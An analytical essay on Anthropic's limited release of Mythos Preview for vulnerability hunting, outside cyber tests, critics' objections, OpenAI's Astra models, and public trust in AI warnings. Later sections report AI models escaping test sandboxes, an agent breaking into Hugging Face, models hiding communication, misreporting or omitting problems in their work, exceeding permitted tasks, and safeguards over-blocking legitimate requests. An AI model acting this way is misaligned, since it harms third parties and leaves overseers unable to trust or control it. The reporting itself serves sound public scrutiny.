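Almost all software contains mistakes. Those that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine are called vulnerabilities, and a program that takes advantage of one is an exploit. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and thought some of them might be less careful. It wanted maintainers of important software to search their own code first.

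Defenders and attackers would ask the model for much the same help, so Anthropic tried to separate them by choosing the users. It set these terms:

- Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
- More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse.
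- Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.
- Anthropic would report publicly on what it had learned within 90 days.

Participants used the model through Anthropic's own service or a large cloud company's, a form of structured access. In 2019, by contrast, some of OpenAI's research partners received a copy of GPT-2.

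Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to offer other equally capable models once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model. OpenAI had set no such condition for releasing GPT-2 in February 2019. But Anthropic would judge for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it did not name a test for them to pass.

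According to *Overview*, hugobowne's outline of the safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability and not because it had to under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic therefore used its discretion, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, and could have released the model generally without breaking its policy.

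### Old flaws and new exploits

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs rely on, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

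An old flaw was not necessarily hard to find, since people may never have looked closely at that code. The FFmpeg case is more impressive for this reason. The developers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them, so outsiders could confirm that they were real. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once it publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company wrote the document before the announcement and has not changed it since.

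Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder collected the main results:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (CyberGym) | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Fully patched programs the model took control of, in a test on about 1,000 open-source projects | 1 | 10 |

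The improvement looks modest on CyberGym and enormous on the Firefox test. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that results like the Firefox one worried Anthropic most. A main reason for the limited release was that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a working attack and combine several flaws into a complete one.

Even on Firefox, the size of the gap depends on what counts as success. hugobowne gives figures of 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6 on a Firefox 147 test, a ratio of between five and six to one. That is still large, but much smaller than 181 to 2. Only 72.4% of Mythos Preview's attempts gave it full control over what the program ran.

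### The British government's tests

Anthropic had run these comparisons itself. The most useful outside check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. The institute had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and could compare it with older models because it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023.

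The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The other kind of test is a cyber range, a practice network where the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment.

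In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as the one between the earlier version's three successes and the newer version's six would still appear by chance about 37% of the time.

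The institute's ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also did not check Anthropic's count of flaws in real software.

The model kept improving as the institute let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) thought the evaluation supported Anthropic's claims. He also relayed Drew Breunig's argument that if a model finds more flaws the more someone spends on it, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do. This would favour rich companies over volunteers who maintain free software, unless somebody funds the volunteers.

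Mythos Preview was also part of a wider trend. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The growth over a year is:

Growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second about 5.9 times. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Anthropic was right that its lead would be short, since OpenAI's model also beat the forecast.

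### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, responded with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport made a similar case at greater length. Newport was answering a New York Times column in which Thomas Friedman had warned that every criminal and terrorist group could hack major infrastructure if the model became widely available.

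Marcus's first objection was that the test had been too easy. Browsers normally run web pages in a sandbox, which separates them from the rest of the computer. Anthropic had turned this protection off for the Firefox test, so the 181 exploits can't be counted as ways to attack ordinary Firefox users. But Opus 4.6 had almost always failed against the same weakened browser, so the test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits than its predecessor, even though it is poor evidence of how much damage Mythos Preview could do.

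Both critics also argued that the model was only slightly better than earlier ones. Newport pointed out that Anthropic's security team had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 unknown flaws, some of them decades old. He saw the rise of about 16 points on CyberGym as no more than solid progress.

Newport was right that Mythos Preview did not introduce a new kind of ability. But when the CyberGym score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, the share of failures fell by about half. The score is also weak evidence of skill at writing exploits, where Anthropic had reported the biggest change. Newport thought people should discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it. He did not discuss the AI Security Institute's independent evaluation, which found a clear improvement over Opus 4.6.

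The objection about cheaper models would matter most for the decision to withhold Mythos Preview. If anyone could find the same flaws with a small model downloaded for free, the restrictions would protect very little. Stanislav Fort, a researcher at the security company AISLE, tested eight existing models on the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight found it. Newport also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found."

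A commenter on Newport's essay replied by quoting AISLE's report. AISLE had shown the models the part of the code containing the flaw, often with a hint about what to look for, and described the results as an upper bound on what the models could do alone. But according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had no human guidance in nearly all the cases where it found a flaw. An operating system has millions of lines of code, so most of the work of finding a flaw is deciding where to look. The model must also avoid raising too many false alarms.

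AISLE answered that well-designed software around a small model could narrow down where the model has to search. That is plausible, since Anthropic also used software to direct its model, but the reader noted that AISLE had not demonstrated it. The reader also noted that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because he quoted a statement from the head of Hugging Face that referred to the same work.

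The cheaper models weaken the case for secrecy, but they don't show that the danger was imaginary. If attackers could already find serious flaws with public models, software companies had even more reason to fix those flaws quickly. Marcus felt that "we were played" about how immediate the threat was, but he still took the demonstration as proof that governments and companies needed to prepare.

### The approaching share sale

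Some critics regard warnings of this kind as a sales method that AI companies have used since GPT-2. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, seven months after the announcement, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A reputation for having the most powerful model would have helped it attract investors and customers, and the launch partners included some of the largest potential customers.

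Neither Marcus nor Newport used the share sale as an argument in these essays, and it would not have settled their technical dispute, because an outside tester can check whether a model finishes a cyber range without knowing why the company announced it. Withholding the model also cost Anthropic revenue from most of its customers, though a company preparing for a share sale of this size might have considered that a good investment.

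On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The promise will mean more if Anthropic delays a profitable model now that it answers to shareholders who paid for growth.

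### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Anthropic had restricted the model to give defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison is encouraging, but it is rough because the two searches covered different versions of Firefox and may not have taken the same effort.

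Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. These are good results for an automated search, although more than a third of the checked flaws were minor or did not exist.

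Fixing the flaws was the slow part. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws of all kinds reported to maintainers and 97 fixed.

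In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He thought journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims until people took for granted that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which he said was "just not true". He gave no test results to support this, and the British tests and Mozilla's experience both suggest that Mythos was better. His complaint about openness is stronger, because Anthropic was asking people to trust totals that they could not yet examine. Anthropic did have a reason for this, since publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

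By September, outsiders could examine more of the record. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, went through Anthropic's public list of reported flaws. Of 26,153 findings, he counted 2,736 on the list and only 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. Its dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals.

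He doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of its checked findings were real, because the list had more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That comparison is a little unfair, since a maintainer can dismiss a mistaken report quickly, while a real flaw stays on the list until somebody repairs it. Withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 9% of the list, roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure, but most of the other findings still had no verdict.

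Garrity's figures on severity are harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The headline claim of thousands of serious flaws began with the model's own ratings. Garrity also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Mythos had reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real. Still, Garrity concluded that AI tools were "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

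His totals seem to cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source code and leave out what companies such as Mozilla found and fixed in their own products. The head start was therefore most useful to organisations with staff ready to make repairs. For much open-source software, the extra months produced a long list of problems that nobody had time to fix.

### The public versions

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

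On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 the following month. It may have been close to finishing the safeguards in May, but it had never published a standard for them, so the public had to accept its judgement that they were now good enough. The release also relied almost entirely on the safeguards, because maintainers had fixed only a small share of the open-source flaws by then.

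The safeguards inconvenienced some people with legitimate work. In early testing, Fable 5.2, the November version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the new safeguards were just as robust, as Anthropic said, the previous version had been blocking many harmless requests. When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model answers it instead, which inconveniences users less than a refusal would.

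Anthropic also let more defenders use the restricted versions. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* summarises Anthropic's extension of the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access that security teams could apply for. Business customers outside the scheme could use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code.

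Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, as saying that successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as the version before it. Grinstead was not neutral, since Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, but he was judging the model by flaws his own team had to fix. His account supports the original argument for restricting Mythos, because each new model was finding serious bugs that the last one had missed.

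### How the case compares with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Deceptive, biased or abusive text in large quantities | Attacks through flaws in widely used software |
| Evidence shown | Text samples and language benchmarks, but no study of misuse | Real flaws that developers had since fixed, and exploit tests against the previous model |
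| Outside checks | A few journalists tried it, and research partners studied it from May | The AI Security Institute had early access and published results within about a week |
| Alternatives available | A much weaker public version, then an equivalent copy after six months | Public models that could find some of the same flaws but wrote far fewer working exploits |
| Cost of withholding | Most researchers could not test the full model or build on it | Most companies and independent researchers could not use it to check their own software |
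| Who got access | Selected journalists, then four named research institutions | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, then about 150 more |
| Condition for release | None stated at first | Safeguards able to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, for later models of the same class |

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, describes the GPT-2 delay as a general precaution by a company that did not know what it had, whereas Anthropic's fear was specific. That contrast is fair, and the type of harm partly explains it. A developer can see whether an exploit works by running it on a test machine. To learn whether a fake article misleads people, OpenAI needed readers.

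OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of every version private and only had to decide which requests to block. This let Anthropic release publicly much sooner than OpenAI, about two months after the announcement, and made the release easier to correct. It also means the most worrying abilities remain restricted, with no date for their general release.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

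OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the company's new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Company officials told reporters that Astra could find more vulnerabilities than OpenAI's best public model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026).

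OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra later that week, but restricted the public version so that it refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, describes OpenAI's plan to give vetted specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, so that they can confirm flaws and analyse malicious software.

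In April, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's next powerful model would show whether Anthropic's restraint was becoming an industry norm. By September, the two companies were handling their strongest models in much the same way. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic, because OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards at the Critical level, and the company had sold access to GPT-3 on controlled terms six years earlier.

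On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, for a different reason. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

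The fear with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview was that people would misuse a model that did what they asked. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model might not do what its users asked, or might mislead them about it afterwards. This makes publicity a less convincing explanation for the decision. Calling a model too good at hacking also advertises it, but few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. The decision, announced the day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, looks more like a manufacturer's decision to hold back a faulty product. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain telling CNBC that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

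An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its escape, according to The Decoder. Help Net Security describes a later test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

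OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra and more tightly restricted. In OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI therefore blocked more requests from users without special access. It acknowledged that this hinders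 some legitimate research and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work that is still permitted.

OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known problems when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credited the company with admitting its models' faults plainly but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. The omissions resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. Jain had spoken of a bar without giving a number, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new model cleared it or OpenAI lowered it.

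## Whether GPT-2 made later warnings less believable

People still bring up GPT-2 when an AI company calls a new model dangerous. It is much harder to show that they believe the new warning less because of GPT-2, or that governments and companies made worse decisions as a result. Someone who doubts a company's motives may still think the danger is real.

### How people used GPT-2 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement had since moved to Anthropic. He accused them of repeating the same routine, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

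Marcus has the order of events right, but a company that honestly withheld a model until it had safeguards would also give a warning, get attention and eventually release something. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer equally capable models later, and Fable 5 blocked the kind of security work that had worried the company. The sequence is therefore weak evidence about whether the delay was honest.

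Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, made a similar argument in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times in April. She wrote that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and "nothing happened beyond stirring greater intrigue" about the company's work. Like many others, she repeated the claim from 2019 headlines that OpenAI had declared the model too dangerous. But she called Anthropic's evidence about Mythos unsettling and said it was difficult to judge the warning without seeing the model. GPT-2 made her suspicious, but she did not treat it as proof that the new warning was false.

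In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face. John Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* begins with GPT-2 and asks who benefits when OpenAI says AI is dangerous, since investors will hear that it is powerful. That is a fair question about how OpenAI told the story, but the evidence for the break-in does not come only from OpenAI. Cho's *AI’s dangerous rush is already raising alarms* reports that Hugging Face's own investigation found 17,600 actions connected with the intrusion in four and a half days. GPT-2 is a poor guide to a case like this, in which the hacked company has its own records of the intrusion.

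Other writers mentioned GPT-2 without dismissing the later warnings. The Decoder recalled that the industry "rolled its eyes" in 2019, then said that Anthropic had brought real evidence. Mint opened its article on Mythos with GPT-2, but said in the summary that Amodei's warnings should not be dismissed. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* used GPT-2 only as the precedent, and found that security experts took Mythos's abilities seriously but did not all accept the most alarming claims. Counting mentions of GPT-2 would therefore exaggerate how often people use it as a reason for disbelief.

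People can doubt a later warning without thinking the GPT-2 warning was unfounded. In *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), a June discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one person called the Mythos warning a "marketing gimmick" but defended the caution of 2019 as more justified, because nobody knew then what a good text generator would do. If GPT-2 had seemed like a false alarm to this person, we would expect them to criticize the 2019 caution too.

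The other comment appeared under the old Slate article that surprisetalk had reposted in April. Its writer listed GPT-2 with several other episodes, including OpenAI's nervousness about an early image generator and rumours that it had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence, so they would have had plenty to complain about even without GPT-2. The same person loved using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

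### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Another participant in the June discussion asked what an AI company could publish that people would accept as sincere. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, answers part of the question:

P(dangerous | warning) = P(warning | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(warning)

The left side is the chance that a model is dangerous, given that its developer has issued a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous and that a laboratory warns about 90% of those. How much a warning raises the chance of danger depends on how often the laboratory also warns about harmless models. The table shows 1,000 models from each of two laboratories.

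| | Laboratory that warns about 10% of its harmless models | Laboratory that warns about 50% of its harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous models | 90 | 90 |
| Warnings about the 900 harmless models | 90 | 450 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 90 ÷ 180 = 50% | 90 ÷ 540 ≈ 17% |

Both laboratories are equally good at spotting danger, but a warning from the one that often warns needlessly is much weaker evidence of it. That warning should still raise a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 17%, so a listener who ignores it completely is also making a mistake.

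The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much one false alarm should weaken the next warning. Suppose a listener can't tell which of the two laboratories is speaking and thinks each is equally likely. A warning then raises their estimate of the chance of danger to 25%. If the model turns out to be harmless, the listener has reason to suspect that the warning came from the laboratory that warns too easily, since it was five times as likely to make this mistake. The next warning from the same laboratory then raises their estimate to about 19% instead of 25%. A single false alarm therefore justifies some loss of belief, but not dismissing everything the laboratory says afterwards.

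Applying this to GPT-2 takes some care. OpenAI had said it was unsure about its decision, so GPT-2 was at most a partial false alarm. To judge a laboratory's warnings, listeners also need to count the harmless models it released without one, which people rarely remember. The warning about Mythos came from a different company, although some of the same people were involved.

An outside check can restore much of a warning's lost credibility. Suppose an independent tester confirms the danger in 90% of dangerous models and wrongly confirms it in 10% of harmless ones. If this tester backs a warning from the less reliable laboratory, the chance of danger rises from 17% to 64%. This works only if the tester does its own tests, because someone who repeats the laboratory's claims also repeats its mistakes and adds no evidence. That is why the British government's tests of Mythos Preview were stronger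 evidence than favourable comments from Anthropic's partners.

Withholding a model can also make a warning more believable if the laboratory loses money by doing so. The less reliable laboratory might then withhold only a tenth of its harmless models, even though it warns about half of them. If it also withholds every dangerous model it warns about, the chance that a model it both warns about and withholds is dangerous would rise back to 50%.

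For its restraint to be believed, however, a laboratory has to give up something valuable. In 2019 OpenAI had no paying customers for its language models, so it gave up little by withholding GPT-2. Anthropic gave up more with Mythos Preview, though its coming share sale makes that example less clear. A laboratory that wants people to believe its restraint would do better to delay something that customers are already waiting for.

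### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Bayes' rule describes how people should respond to false alarms, but people may respond differently. Some of the most relevant research concerns tornado warnings in the United States, though it is only an analogy. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the earlier warnings had been false. But a decade later, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents' impressions of that rate also bore little relation to the actual rate.

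If people misjudge the record of a warning system they live with, they may well misjudge the record of AI companies, whose warnings most of them know only from the news. GPT-2's reputation would then affect their trust in later warnings more than what happened in 2019. But tornado warnings come from a public agency with nothing to sell, while an AI company profits from the model it warns about. Residents also soon find out whether there was a tornado, whereas misuse of a language model can stay hidden.

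There is less direct research on warnings about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University in March 2026. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that very advanced AI would cause human extinction. The median estimate of the chance that unrestricted AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

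Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered it and nobody raised it. Hearing many such warnings might make people harder to convince, but experts also have firmer opinions and have already heard most of the arguments, which could also explain the difference.

The people at the event had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The speakers were also not a company warning about its own product. The survey shows that warnings about AI can still persuade newcomers in 2026, but not whether knowing about GPT-2 makes people resist them.

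Nobody appears to have published a study testing whether GPT-2 made later warnings less believable. Researchers would have to show the same new warning to people who had just read about GPT-2 and to people who had not. A third group could read an account that included OpenAI's doubts and the Cornell experiments, which would show whether any loss of trust came from the facts or the headlines.

### What Americans said about the warnings

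In September 2026, many Americans believed the most serious warnings about AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 adults, carried out by the research firm Public First for Politico. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that only 26% in the same survey thought AI leaders were giving these warnings as a marketing stunt.

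The other 74% did not necessarily believe the warnings, since some may have had no opinion. The question also concerned human extinction, a much larger claim than OpenAI's warning about fake news and spam. Even so, people who saw at least a moderate risk outnumbered those who saw a marketing stunt by more than two to one. This result would be surprising if earlier false alarms had ruined the companies' credibility with the general public.

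Distrust of AI companies can even make people take a warning more seriously. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Most respondents also wanted the federal government to play a major part in setting safety standards. They thought the public needed protection and did not trust the companies to provide it. A survey that measures only trust in AI companies therefore can't show whether people believe the warnings.

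Comparing polls from different years is risky too. In 2023, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, whereas 48% supported a pause in the 2026 Politico survey. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people had grown tired of warnings, because the questions differed. YouGov had described a short, partial pause and told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted it. The Reuters/Ipsos question was different again, with 55% saying that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

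These surveys cover the whole population, and many of the people in them have probably never heard of GPT-2. There could still be an effect among programmers, technology journalists and AI researchers, who know the story and explain new models to everyone else. The examples from Hacker News and the newspaper columns come from these groups. If the GPT-2 decision did lasting damage to belief in warnings, it would most likely show up among them, but none of the polls surveyed them separately.

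### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies could point to actual incidents as well as fears. According to Cho, the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated secretly, found a way onto the internet and broke into the other company, although nobody had ordered them to. Cho thought the situation was too serious to dismiss the warnings as a scheme to hold back rivals such as China.

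Public concern had been growing before the attack, which makes the attack's effect hard to isolate. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In May, Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* cited an Economist/YouGov poll in which 70% thought AI was moving too fast. In October, after the summer's news, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The two polls used different samples, so the lower figure does not show that concern had fallen, but it gives no sign of a jump either.

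Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question in August and September, before and after part of this period. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. This small rise could be due to chance. If the August sample was about as large as the September one and opinion had not changed, the two polls would still differ by at least three points about 12% of the time. News of the attack also came out before August, so the August figure might already have included much of any effect.

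The summer may have changed what people feared about AI more than how many were afraid. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans in September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That fear fits what happened to Hugging Face, but it also fits decades of films. A truck driver in Fortune's article, for example, mentioned *Terminator*.

Another event makes the September polls harder to interpret. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views, though one person can account for several views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Politico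 survey began four days later.

Fortune (2026) compared the response to Coxon with the response to earlier warnings. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, there was no public backlash against the technology to help him. There was still little backlash a year later, when two leading safety researchers left OpenAI. By September 2026, people were already angry about the data centres that run AI systems.

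The most recent warning received far more attention than the earlier ones, but it should have received the least if years of unfulfilled warnings had worn people out. Fortune's explanation is that people listen to a warning when it fits a complaint they already have, and this could easily outweigh any memory of GPT-2. The attention doesn't show that people believed the warning, since some of those who shared Coxon's post may have been mocking it.

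### Other reasons to distrust the warnings

Critics had many other reasons to doubt later warnings. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) treats such statements as "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. He lists them with Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's prediction that a person would soon walk on Mars.

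Jones writes that none of the AI warnings has come true, but it is too early to judge a warning about the next ten years. In 2004, Gates predicted that spam would end within two years, so anyone could check his forecast by 2006. Even if Hubinger's estimate is correct, the chance of survival is almost 90%, so another few years without a disaster would prove very little. People may still experience such a warning as a false alarm, because they hear it repeatedly and their lives continue.

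Jones also says the public is growing more suspicious of the companies' claims, but he gives no figures, and the Politico survey suggests the opposite. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which also rejects the warnings, complains instead that people believe the industry too easily. It describes a television presenter who could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate reasonable.

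The companies' own behaviour also casts doubt on their warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, so critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing. This problem would exist even if GPT-2 had never been built, and it gets worse as the companies spend more, whereas the memory of 2019 will probably fade.

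A company can reply that if it stopped, less careful competitors would continue. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to make money would say the same thing. Coxon had left his job and insisted that his post was not a marketing trick, but some commentators remained unconvinced, according to Interia's Polish news report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*

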